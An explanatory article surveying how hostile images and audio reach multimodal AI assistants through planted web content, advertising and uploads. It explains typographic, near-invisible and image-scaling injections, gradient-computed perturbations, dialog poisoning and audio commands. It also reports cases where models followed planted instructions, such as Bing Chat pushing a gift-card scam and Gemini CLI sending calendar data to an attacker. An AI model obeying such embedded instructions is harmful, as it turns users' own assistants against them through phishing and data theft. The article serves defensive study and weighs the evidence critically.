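# Clickjacking, malicious advertising and compromised web pages as routes for hostile images and audio into AI assistants

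## How an outsider's image or sound reaches a chatbot

A multimodal assistant is a chatbot that accepts images or sound as well as text. People use them to identify a plant, read a foreign bill or transcribe a lecture, and many of the files they submit come from strangers. An attacker can prepare an image or audio file that steers the AI model processing it. Such files are called hostile media, and the instruction the attacker wants the model to follow, or the text the attacker wants it to repeat, is called the payload. The attacker only has to put the file where the victim will find it and get the victim to ask the chatbot about it, which doesn't require access to the victim's account.

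Several older web techniques could deliver a hostile image or audio file. Clickjacking disguises or covers part of a page so that a click does something the user did not intend. Malicious advertising uses paid advertising systems to place harmful content or links on legitimate sites. An attacker can also break into a page that people already trust, or build a new one. Researchers have shown since 2023 that hostile media can steer models, and *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a paper on using images to extract stored documents, treats the visual channel as well established and does not claim it as a new contribution. There is far less evidence about the delivery routes, and much of it concerns hidden text or AI systems that browse on their own.

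### One stream of input

Before a language model processes an input, software cuts it into tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of one, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. According to *Understand and count tokens*, part of Google's documentation for its Gemini models, a token of text covers about four characters. An image of up to 384 pixels a side counts as 258 tokens, and a larger one counts as 258 for each tile of 768 by 768 pixels. Sound counts as 32 tokens a second, so a one-minute recording comes to about 1,920. The system instructions, in which a developer tells the model how to behave, count toward the same total. If a user uploads a small picture from the web and types "What is wrong with this leaf?", the user's question supplies about seven tokens and the picture, made by someone else, supplies 258.

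Those figures are there mainly for billing. The machinery behind them is easier to see in open models, and Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe it for two of them, LLaVA and PandaGPT. A separate network, the encoder, converts the picture into vectors. Its makers train it so that a picture and a sentence describing that picture land near each other. The language model then receives both sets of vectors joined end to end:

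output = D( T(question) ∥ E(image) )

Here T turns the typed question into vectors, E does the same for the image, ∥ joins the two lists of vectors, and D is the language model itself, which predicts the reply one token at a time. PandaGPT handles audio the same way, with a sound encoder in place of E. Image vectors and word vectors are the same kind of object, but they are not interchangeable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to find an image whose vectors would match those of a written command, but they could not and had to plant their commands by another method.

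Nothing in the formula records where the image came from. Chat systems label messages by sender, but these labels don't identify who made an image. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models ought to behave, every message carries a role such as developer, user or tool, which the application sets. A picture that a user uploads is part of the user's message, so it carries the user's role even if a stranger made it. Under the spec, images, audio, attachments and tool outputs have "no authority by default", and the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. A user can override this default, for instance by asking the assistant to follow the recipe in a photograph. The spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that its production models do not yet fully match it.

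A rule that a model has learned is weaker than a barrier that software enforces. David C explains the difference by comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a database executes text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the text as an instruction. A language model cannot offer such a guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Marking outside content as data, or training the model to rank instructions above it, lowers the risk, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove it. On this view, current models have no security boundary inside the prompt to stop untrusted input from gaining influence.

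### The user as victim

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the resulting attack its standard name, indirect prompt injection, in which a model serving an innocent user follows instructions that someone else has hidden in third-party content. Most earlier work on prompt injection had looked at people typing tricks into their own chatbots. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a chatbot reads web pages, emails or documents, anyone who can write to those sources can reach the model. They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. One hidden prompt asked the chatbot to convince users that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account, and Bing Chat added its own time limit to hurry them. Some prompts that ended the session when a user typed them worked when they arrived indirectly.

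Most of their cases depend on a chatbot that fetches content, but in what they call a user-driven injection, a person copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT without noticing the payload. They also foresaw that prompts could be hidden in pictures once models accepted them, and built an example. A hostile picture that a user uploads combines the two ideas. Later definitions do not always cover this combination. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) requires the malicious content to enter the prompt "through application logic". That wording fits a search tool better than a person dragging a file into a chat window. Read strictly, it excludes the user as vector, meaning someone who unknowingly carries hostile media from the web into the assistant.

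Jailbreaking is a different attack from indirect injection, even when it uses the same kind of file. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and supplies the hostile image to make the chatbot break its safety rules. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes indirect injection as moving the user from attacker to victim. The two can overlap because a hidden instruction may also aim to break a safety rule, and Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be one goal of prompt injection.

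The distinction between a jailbreaker and an outsider affects what a test result shows. A jailbreaker chooses the question that goes with the image, sees the reply and tries again. An outsider who has left an image on a website can do none of that, so a successful image jailbreak shows that pixels can steer the model, but not whether an outsider could steer it too. Defences also differ. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a payload meant for an innocent user need not look dangerous. In an example from *DE-FIVE* (2026), a paper on detecting hostile images, a doctored résumé leads the model to report that the candidate is "Highly Recommended for Interview", which no safety rule forbids.

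### An attacker who works blind

Bagdasaryan and colleagues defined a precise threat model for pictures that users themselves bring to a chatbot. A threat model states who attacks, what they know and what they can do. In this one, the user and the model are benign, nobody has tampered with the model beforehand, and the attacker contributes only the file. The researchers assume that the user will ask the chatbot about the file, but that the attacker neither sees nor controls what passes between user and chatbot before or after that query. The attacker also doesn't know how the user will phrase the query, so the researchers propose preparing the file against a set of plausible questions.

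The attacker sees neither the user's question nor the chatbot's answer and has to guess at both. The published experiments test an easier case, in which every image dialogue opens with "Can you describe this image?" and every audio dialogue with the matching request about a sound. It is therefore unclear how well a payload works when the user asks an unusual question.

The threat model assumes an attacker who is strong in another respect, with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the AI model's inner workings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues defended this as realistic because companies release capable models openly and the code of closed ones may leak. Later work depends less on this assumption. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, embedded instructions in ordinary photographs and attacked GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, without access to its internals.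 They tried 12 ways of wording the instruction. Their best configuration achieved the attack's stated goal in up to 64% of trials while keeping the instruction inconspicuous.

Building on Greshake's work, Bagdasaryan and colleagues claimed in their 2023 paper that outsiders can reach a chatbot even when it is cut off from the network. An isolated chatbot cannot fetch outside content or act on outside systems and sees only what its user gives it, but the user may give it a stranger's file. They suggest the file could reach the user as a picture in a marketing email, a photograph attached to a job application or a WhatsApp voice message. In one further sentence, they add that attackers can implant files in websites and lure users "via clickjacking, advertising banners, etc."

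The paper's experiments did not test either lure. They ran LLaVA and PandaGPT on one graphics card, with the hostile file already in the conversation, and involved no web page, advertisement or unsuspecting user. The paper is good evidence that a file can steer these two models once it is in the conversation, but it only suggests a plausible way for the file to get there.

### From planted file to harm

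Suppose Ruth's tomato plants have brown spots on their leaves. For an attack on her to work, five things must happen: the attacker plants a file, something lures her to it, she submits it to the chatbot, the model processes it, and the answer does harm.

An attacker might hide an instruction in a chart of diseased leaves to make an assistant recommend a certain "free plant clinic" website. The attacker has to publish the chart somewhere, such as their own site, a hacked gardening page or a paid advertisement. The instruction must also still work after any resizing and compression the file goes through on its way to the assistant.

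Next, Ruth has to see it. Greshake and colleagues mention search engine optimisation, which moves a page up the search results, as one way to bring visitors to a poisoned site. A banner ad with the question "Which blight do you have?" would be another. The attacker also needs those visitors to be people who habitually ask a chatbot about pictures.

Then Ruth saves the chart, uploads it and types her question. Web tricks help the attacker least at this step, because a hijacked click can open a page or start a download but doesn't usually put a picture in a chat window with a question beside it. The attacker needs a picture that Ruth will want to ask about, such as a crowded chart with tiny labels, and her question must resemble the ones the attacker prepared for.

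Once the file reaches the chatbot, the payload must work against the model Ruth uses, and it must work on this occasion, because chatbots give varying replies to identical input. It also helps the attacker if the assistant still answers her question properly, because a reply that ignored the leaves and talked only about a website would look strange. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that LLaVA could keep discussing what a picture showed while following the instruction blended into it.

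Finally, the answer has to cause harm. Ruth reads that her plants probably have early blight, and that the plant clinic can draw up a treatment plan. The clinic asks for her card number. An isolated chatbot cannot open the link or spend her money, so the attacker needs Ruth to trust the reply enough to do both herself. Greshake and colleagues worried that people might trust such output more than they would a phishing email. The attacker never sees the conversation, so the first sign of success is Ruth's arrival at the site. She may well notice something wrong before then. In the variant that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call dialog poisoning, which is meant to control the rest of the conversation, the chatbot prints the planted instruction in its first reply, and they acknowledge that this is not stealthy.

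Every step loses some of the people who came through the one before. For a visitor who has already reached the page,

P(harm) = P(submits the file) × P(model follows the payload, once submitted) × P(user acts on the answer, once steered)

Laboratory success rates estimate the middle term, the chance that an uploaded file steers the chatbot's answer. Suppose, for illustration, that one visitor in a thousand uploads the chart. Even at the 64% success rate that Nagaraja and colleagues report for their best configuration, the attacker would get one steered answer for roughly every 1,560 visitors, and some of the visitors who got one would ignore it. The attack may still be worthwhile because one planted file can reach any number of people with no extra effort. *The Promptware Kill Chain* makes the same point about poisoned content generally.

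### Three ways in

Ruth saved the chart and gave it to the chatbot herself. The same page could reach an AI model in two other ways that don't require her to save anything.

A browser assistant reads the open page when the user asks it to. Greshake and colleagues tested an early one, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, by putting instructions in the comments of a page's code, where a visitor would not see them. The instructions still affected the model. Here the user only has to open the page and ask for a summary, so the third step in Ruth's story almost disappears. But the hidden instructions were text. An assistant that works from a page's text may never process the pixels of the chart, and the experiment does not show what would happen if it did. *Walking the Embedding Space* notes that current filters against prompt injection inspect text and do not examine an accompanying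 image.

A web agent, an AI system that reads pages and clicks or types on a user's behalf, can be attacked without luring a person. The attacker only needs to get content onto a page the agent visits. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press article, reports results from StakeBench, a benchmark of attacks on shopping agents. When researchers altered one product's image and left the text, ratings and page structure unchanged, the rate at which the agent selected that product rose from 10% to 76.67%. Across 3,168 trials with two agents, indirect injections of all kinds succeeded between about 42% and 68% of the time. These figures measure what an agent picks and cannot serve as an estimate of Ruth's risk, which depends on a person finding the picture interesting, uploading it, reading the reply and believing it.

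The possible damage also differs. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An attack that works on an uploaded file does not necessarily work on an agent. A picture tuned to the request "Can you describe this image?" may have no effect if it reaches the agent as a thumbnail in a screenshot during a shopping task. An instruction in a page's hidden comments, which worked on the Edge sidebar, never reaches Ruth's chatbot if she uploads only the picture.

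## Images that carry instructions

If Ruth uploads only the chart, the payload has to be in its pixels. An attacker can write it in ordinary letters, which requires almost no knowledge of the model. They can also arrange the pixels so that letters appear only when the chatbot service shrinks the image. A third method is to compute a faint pattern that contains no letters but still pushes the model towards words the attacker has chosen. This requires a copy of the model or a similar one, and outsiders don't have copies of the models behind most commercial chatbots.

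### Text printed on the picture

The simplest hostile image is a picture with an instruction written on it. A user can see the text but, on a crowded chart, may take it for a caption or a copyright line. The model receives the same image, and current models read printed text well. The attacker only needs to know that the model can read and roughly what people will ask it.

In 2023, attackers could not rely on models to read instructions written in images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried adding text prompts to pictures, but this did not work on LLaVA or PandaGPT. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, a 2025 paper, tested models with a photograph of a tiger that had an instruction written across it. The researchers asked what the image showed and, as a control, what text was on it, to distinguish models that failed to read the instruction from those that read it but still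 described the tiger. Larger models were more likely to follow the instruction. Earlier work reviewed in *Walking the Embedding Space* found the same effect in many model families, without access to the models' internals.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results make the attack look easier than it is. In many earlier tests, the user's request was missing, generic or chosen by the attacker, so nothing competed with the sentence in the picture. The paper counts the experiment by Nagaraja and colleagues, which had a 64% success rate, among these tests. Ruth asks a real question, so the attack works only if the assistant follows the planted sentence rather than her question.

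Chen and colleagues therefore give the model a specific job in their tests, such as extracting a field from a form. An attack succeeds only if the model reveals private information from its context or issues a command to an outside tool with exactly the name and arguments the attacker wanted. Under these conditions, earlier methods of writing instructions into an image succeeded at most 18% of the time against commercial models. They suggest that models may get less training in following instructions in images, and so treat text in an image as something to report on.

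They then built a stronger attack, which puts one short, visible line of text at the top of the picture. The line dictates the model's output instead of trying to persuade the model to do a different task, and a second AI model keeps rewording it until it works. For tool commands, the attack succeeded at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it succeeded more often at extracting private information. On open models, its success rate exceeded 82%.

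These percentages do not translate directly into a risk for Ruth. The attacker in these experiments can try the image on the target and watch the response. Someone planting a chart can test it on their own account but still has to guess what Ruth will type, although Chen and colleagues found that some of their images also worked with other requests and other models. An isolated chatbot has no tools to command. Getting it to include a web address in its answer may be easier than commanding tools, because it does not require exact syntax, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

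An attacker can also make the letters hard to see. A colour image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255. If letters differ from their background by only a few steps, a person can't see them, but the model still receives the numbers. DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security software, announced that near-invisible text, such as white on white, had steered GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In its example, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. An image in a public code repository led the model to also add a login system, with administrator credentials that let the attacker in. These findings come from a press release and deserve some caution. For instance, DeepKeep claims in it that little more than one academic paper has addressed the subject, but Chen and colleagues cite about twenty on attacks against models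 that accept images.

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* that a barely visible line of text in an image had little influence on the answer unless the user drew the model's attention to it, for example by asking whether the picture contained any text. A request to read out the tiny labels on a chart would presumably also draw attention to the text, but a question like "What is wrong with this leaf?" might not.

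### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Many services shrink large images before the model processes them. The user sees the full-size picture but the model receives the smaller one, and an attacker can make the two show different things. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which showed that a picture with no visible text could reveal a legible instruction when shrunk.

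The trick works because shrinking discards information in a predictable way. Software computes each pixel of the small picture as a weighted average of pixels in the large one:

small pixel = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The p's are the values of nearby pixels in the original. The w's are weights that add up to one, and the algorithm sets them by position, regardless of what the picture shows. If a service reduces an image from 4,000 pixels a side to 1,000, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. The simplest algorithm, called nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from the block and ignores the other 15. An attacker who knows which pixel it copies can control the entire small picture by changing a sixteenth of the pixels in the large one. The remaining pixels still show tomato leaves, and the altered ones look like scattered specks.

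Other common algorithms, bilinear and bicubic, blend several pixels. Bicubic blends 16, but some count more than others, and the attacker concentrates on those. Trail of Bits relates this to sampling theory. When a pattern changes faster than it is sampled, the samples can form a different pattern.

The attacker must know how the service shrinks pictures, because software libraries implement the same algorithm in slightly different ways and an image built for one may fail on another. Trail of Bits had to work out each product's method by submitting test patterns and studying the distortions that came back. Knowing the AI model matters less, because the shrunken picture it receives contains ordinary readable text.

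Attacks on image scaling are older than multimodal chatbots. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal traces them to a paper presented at a USENIX conference in 2019, and shows a picture of sheep that image-recognition software identifies as a white wolf once the picture is shrunk. These attacks changed which object the software recognised. Newer attacks carry instructions, and *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) sets a different test for them. The instruction must show up in the model's answer about the resized picture but not in its answer about the full-size one. This excludes cases in which the model could have read the text at full size.

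Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on these Google products, and on Genspark, an AI assistant from another company:

- Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, a tool for developers
- Gemini's web interface and its programming interface
- Google Assistant on an Android phone

In the best-known demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, and the hidden text made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The assistant could do this because it was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the connection approved every action automatically. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken image, and Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size one. A chatbot without such connections could not have sent the calendar data, but the hidden text could still have changed its answer. Of these products,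 Gemini's web interface is the closest to what Ruth uses. The post does not report how often the demonstrations worked.

It is unclear what the vendors did about the attack. Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* mentions a fix or a response from Google or Genspark. According to the podcast Daily Security Review, a second-hand source, Google argues that the attack needs non-default settings, such as automatic approval of tool commands. But Trail of Bits's post describes automatic approval as part of the default configuration for Zapier's connection, so the two companies may have different defaults in mind. Google's argument also applies only to the theft of the calendar, because changing the approval setting would not stop the hidden text from reaching the model.

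Trail of Bits advises services to limit the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a service must transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive. That would help Ruth, who would see the hidden sentence before she asked her question.

A later study, *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), does report success rates for an automated system that adjusts the picture in response to the target model's answers. It succeeded in 84.5% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, against an average of 32.1% for pictures prepared without such feedback. An attacker could adjust the picture in advance on their own account and then publish the finished file, but Ruth has to upload that file unchanged. If the website serves a reduced copy, or she takes a screenshot instead of saving the original, the pixels no longer match the ones the attacker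 chose, and the hidden text will probably appear blurred or not at all.

### Patterns without words

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small, computed changes to an image's pixels that alter a model's output. The picture looks normal to a person, or slightly noisy or smudged, and contains no text for the model to read. The encoder turns the altered pixels into vectors that make the attacker's words the most probable reply.

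Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attempt to match the vectors of a written command failed partly for lack of room, because PandaGPT's encoder compresses an entire input into one vector of the size that its language model uses for a single token. They then worked backwards from the reply they wanted. In the notation used earlier for the model's output, they looked for the changes that

minimise over δ:  L( D( T(question) ∥ E(image + δ) ), y* )

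Here δ (delta) is the perturbation, a list with one change for every colour value in the picture, so image + δ is the doctored file. T, E, ∥ and D mean the same as before. The text that the attacker wants is y*. L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing that text. The researchers used a standard loss called cross-entropy:

L = − Σₜ log P( y*ₜ | question, image + δ, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁ )

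This loss adds up one term for each token t of the wanted text. A token that the model gives a probability of 1% adds about 4.6, and one at 90% adds about 0.1. A low total means the model is likely to write the whole text. When scoring each token, the researchers feed in the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would not yet have written them.

To lower the loss, they calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising or reducing each colour value would help. They then move all the values slightly in the helpful direction and repeat. The calculation runs backwards from the reply through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, so it requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, which is why the threat model includes white-box access. They use plausible questions in place of the user's own.

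The formula does not limit the size of the perturbation δ, and the researchers were not trying to hide it. Even so, in several examples it changed only an unimportant part of the image and looked like a processing fault.

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and PandaGPT, which are small by today's standards. A doctored picture made PandaGPT answer a request for a description with a phishing message. Other pictures made LLaVA talk like a pirate, or mention a cow while correctly describing the scene. The researchers also altered a well-known painting of a crying boy to carry an instruction to explain how to burn down a house. Doctored sound clips had similar effects on PandaGPT. The researchers call these demonstrations proofs of concept, report no success rates, and warn that the examples may not be fully reproducible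 because the models' replies vary.

### How one reply steers the next

The phishing message was a single planted reply. Dialog poisoning uses such a reply to influence the rest of the conversation.

A chatbot of this kind keeps track of a conversation by rereading it. At each turn the software feeds the model the earlier questions and answers along with the new question. If the image forces the model to write an instruction w as its first reply, the second turn looks like this:

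reply 2 = D( question 1 ∥ image ∥ w ∥ question 2 )

The instruction, w, is now plain text in the transcript, where it appears as something the assistant wrote, and the perturbation is no longer needed. The model follows w as it would any other instruction in the conversation. How well it does so depends on its ability to follow instructions and keep track of context, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected more capable models to accept more sophisticated instructions.

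The researchers describe two ways to place the instruction in the assistant's forced reply. The reply can include a marker that opens the user's turn, which makes the instruction look as if the user had typed it. Software may strip out such markers, so they preferred the second way, in which the assistant says that it will follow the instruction.

The chatbot might describe the spots on Ruth's leaves and add that it will always recommend a certain plant clinic. If she ignores the remark and asks how often to feed her tomatoes, the answer may mention the clinic again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase could make the remark less conspicuous. The effect lasts only while the first reply remains in the transcript. Unless the chatbot carries memories between conversations, Ruth can end it by starting a new conversation without the picture.

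### Changed answers and delivered payloads

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured how often a faint pattern gets the attacker's words into an answer. Their threat model fits Ruth's case well. A user uploads a picture to an assistant and asks an innocent question, and the attacker controls only the pixels. They argue that published success rates for such attacks, often 60 to 80%, combine trials in which the answer merely changes with trials in which it contains what the attacker wanted. If a description of a dog turns into a jumble of text fragments, the attack has disturbed the model, but the attacker has gained nothing.

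The researchers chose seven short payloads, including a web address, a request for a card number, a false claim about an election and a fake support address. For each payload, they computed an abstract image that pushed a group of two, three or four open models towards outputting it, whatever the question. These images were obviously not photographs, so the researchers used a previously published tool to convert each one into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary pictures. The noise could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

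Liu and Lao produced 147 doctored pictures this way. They asked each model 15 questions about each doctored picture and the same questions about the clean version, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. A program compared the wording of each pair. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assessed whether the meaning had changed and whether any of the payload appeared in the answer about the doctored picture.

| Outcome | All 6,615 pairs | Without BLIP-2 (4,410 pairs) |
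|---|---|---|
| Wording disturbed | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Meaning substantially or completely changed | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Any trace of the payload | 0.756% (50 pairs) | 1.13% |
| A related phrase or better | 0.287% (19 pairs) | 0.43% |
| The payload verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) | 0.045% |

The right-hand column shows the results recalculated without BLIP-2, one of the four models. BLIP-2 supplied 2,205 of the pairs, and its answers never changed. Liu and Lao call it immune and suggest that a narrow passage between its encoder and its language model filters out the noise. According to their appendix, however, BLIP-2 repeated the question for clean and doctored pictures alike, so its answers cannot show whether it resists an attack. For the other three models, nearly every answer was disturbed, and about one in ninety contained a trace of the payload.

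Most of those traces are slight. In 31 of the 50 pairs, the judge found only a fragment related to the payload's theme, such as "PRESIDENT" when the payload was about an election. Both near-verbatim cases involved the web address and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Liu and Lao describe one of them in detail. The user asked for all the text in a screenshot of Python code, and the model reported a web browser and printed the attacker's address, but left out the word "visit" that accompanied it in the payload.

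Pictures of documents were the most vulnerable. Some trace of the payload appeared in 13 of 945 pairs for the scanned bill and 11 for the code screenshot, against 8 for a photograph of a dog. Liu and Lao attribute this to how easily the payload fits into the model's answer. A description of a bill already contains names, numbers and payment details, so a small change can turn one of them into an account number. When describing the dog, a model is likely to write about little else. A request to extract all the text also prompts the model to list strings, which can include a web address.

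That explanation is plausible, but the counts behind it are small and do not all fit. A screenshot of a web page and a photograph of a cat had 5 traces each, and a screenshot of a chat had none. In one case with the bill, DeepSeek-VL, another of the models, listed a bank name and an account number that the bill did not show, and Liu and Lao count this as partial delivery of the request for a card number. But a model that can hardly make out a bill might invent bank details without any payload. Liu and Lao compared the doctored bill with a clean one, not with a bill under meaningless noise of the same strength.

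The checks on the results are also limited. The labeller that the paper calls human was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. Claude and DeepSeek agreed fairly well on whether a payload had arrived, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a sample of 110 pairs, DeepSeek missed a few of the weaker traces that Claude had marked, so the 0.756% figure may be slightly low. All four target models have fewer than four billion parameters. Liu and Lao tested a commercial model only once, by manually uploading the code screenshot to GPT-4o through ChatGPT. GPT-4o remarked on the distortion, read the code correctly and did not print the address. They kept no transcript, and a single upload would be weak evidence even with a transcript.

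The low delivery rate also reflects how Liu and Lao made their pictures. They acknowledge that the second tool, which turns the abstract image into faint noise, destroys much of the exact wording. The fake support address, for example, became a different company's address. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had no such step, because they computed each perturbation for a specific picture and model. Liu and Lao credit Schlarmann and Hein (2023) with steering captions to chosen web addresses by changing colour values by a single step. Faint changes can evidently carry exact words when the attacker has the model and tailors the picture to it. The noise in *VisInject* came from a general-purpose tool and rarely carried exact words.

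### Transfer to closed models

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the models' weights secret, so outsiders cannot compute gradients for them. Attackers therefore usually compute the perturbation on open models and hope that it transfers. Recent papers report that it often does. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

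These figures seem to contradict Liu and Lao's fraction of a percent, but they count something else. Ding and colleagues explain the usual design. The attacker picks a second picture as the target and looks for the changes that

maximise over δ:  similarity( E(image + δ), E(target image) )

This formula has no y*. The attacker chooses a picture for the model to describe but does not choose the wording. The 66.7% figure comes from 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures. Both papers report an average similarity score alongside the success rate, which is consistent with testing whether the model's descriptions changed.

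*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives an example of such a success. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 an altered picture of a panda through the models' ordinary browser interfaces, and all three described a dog. An altered picture of a pizza was described as a scene with elephants. Such errors could do harm, for instance if a chatbot called a diseased plant healthy, but they would not make it tell Ruth to visit a website.

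Even for descriptions, the success rate depends heavily on how close the match must be. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, success rates in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) range from 3.3% on GPT-5.2 to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports 80% on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but scores by the class of object the model names. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asks open models only whether a picture and a caption match.

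Chen and colleagues tested two gradient-based transfer methods on attacks that had to deliver a payload, and both scored 0% on every model, open or commercial. They suggest that transfer is harder than it is with classifiers because language models have far more possible outputs. A classifier with 1,000 categories has 1,000 possible answers, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token replies, of which the attacker wants one. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) had reported hidden instructions that transferred between models with different architectures, but Chen and colleagues class that attack too as ineffective against the leading closed models.

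Ding and colleagues tried to close the gap by using a picture of the wanted sentence as the target and adding a faint overlay of the same words. They report that this makes closed models, including GPT-5, produce chosen sentences, and that it beats earlier methods by a large margin. In Chen and colleagues' tests, neither this method nor another that writes instructions into the image succeeded more than 18% of the time on commercial models. The results differ partly because Ding and colleagues counted a reply that contained or implied the target as a success, whereas Chen and colleagues required a working tool command or a leaked secret. An attacker who wants a clinic recommended to Ruth needs something closer to the looser definition, so 18% may understate the danger to her. Still, the one-line attack that succeeded at least 47% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests used text that anyone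 could read, so an attacker without a copy of the model has little reason to prefer computed noise.

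## Sounds that carry instructions

Ruth could look over the chart of diseased leaves in a few seconds before she uploaded it, but checking a 40-minute gardening talk for a planted sentence takes 40 minutes. People often ask for a transcript because they don't want to spend that long listening, so she may submit the file without playing it. At Google's rate of 32 tokens a second, the talk comes to 76,800 tokens, and a three-second sentence takes up about a hundred of them.

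Sound can also reach an assistant without an upload. A chatbot receives an image only when somebody provides it, but a smart speaker's microphone picks up whatever is playing in the room, including sound from a television or a web page open on a laptop.

The simplest way to put an instruction in a recording is to say it aloud, but anyone listening will hear it. An attacker can also distort the speech or bury it under music or another voice, so that people hear something but don't make out a command. A computed perturbation changes the waveform, the list of numbers that describes the sound, to exploit how a particular model processes those numbers, and it contains no hidden speech. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a spoken prompt to a recording did not work on their models, so they used computed perturbations in their PandaGPT demonstrations. Household voice assistants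 of that period and earlier, however, responded to any voice that said the right words.

### The Whopper advertisement

In January 2017 a television presenter described how a six-year-old girl had ordered a $162 dollhouse through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. According to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list the ingredients...*, his words prompted several viewers' Amazon speakers to start ordering dollhouses too.

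Burger King did the same thing on purpose that April. In its 15-second television advertisement, an employee explained that there was no time to list what goes into the Whopper. As Digiday reported, he then turned to the camera and said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The wake phrase "OK Google" makes a Google device treat what follows as a request. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out a description of the burger. Phones responded as well, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, which described the advertisement as probably the first to trigger such devices deliberately. The campaign's entry for the Cannes Lions (2017) advertising awards claims that it set off thousands of them.

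The description came from Wikipedia, which anyone could edit, so for a while strangers could change the answer to the question in Burger King's ad. IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* reports that pranksters added "toenails" and "cyanide" to the burger's entry before other editors restored and locked it.

Google stopped its devices from answering the advertisement within three hours of the broadcast, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Burger King Spams Google Home With New TV Commercial* (2017). The devices still answered people who asked the same question, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017). Google had evidently blocked the recording rather than the question, so a new recording might have needed a new block.

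The episode is good evidence that a spoken command in an ordinary advertisement can make devices in people's homes respond without a request from their owners. But the command was a harmless question that everyone in the room could hear. The devices also predate assistants built on large language models, so we can infer little from the episode about how much priority a current model would give an overheard instruction relative to its user's request.

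### Commands that people cannot make out

Researchers had already looked for commands that a device would recognise but a person would not. *LeakyPick* (2020), a paper on detecting devices that eavesdrop, summarises the early work. One group distorted recorded speech so that recognition software could understand it but people could not. Others hid commands in music, because garbled speech might alert someone nearby. Researchers also made small changes to a waveform so that DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recogniser, transcribed a different sentence.

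The early tests took place at close range. *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers attacked Google Now, a predecessor of Google Assistant, from loudspeakers about 30 and 50 centimetres away. People could still hear the commands as noise. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) made the method less dependent on knowing the target by exploiting the signal processing that most recognisers share. Their noise-like commands worked on all 12 systems they tried, seven of them proprietary.

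Ultrasound removes the audible noise. The attacker uses the command, s, to vary the strength of a tone too high for people to hear:

x = (1 + m·s) · cos(2πft)

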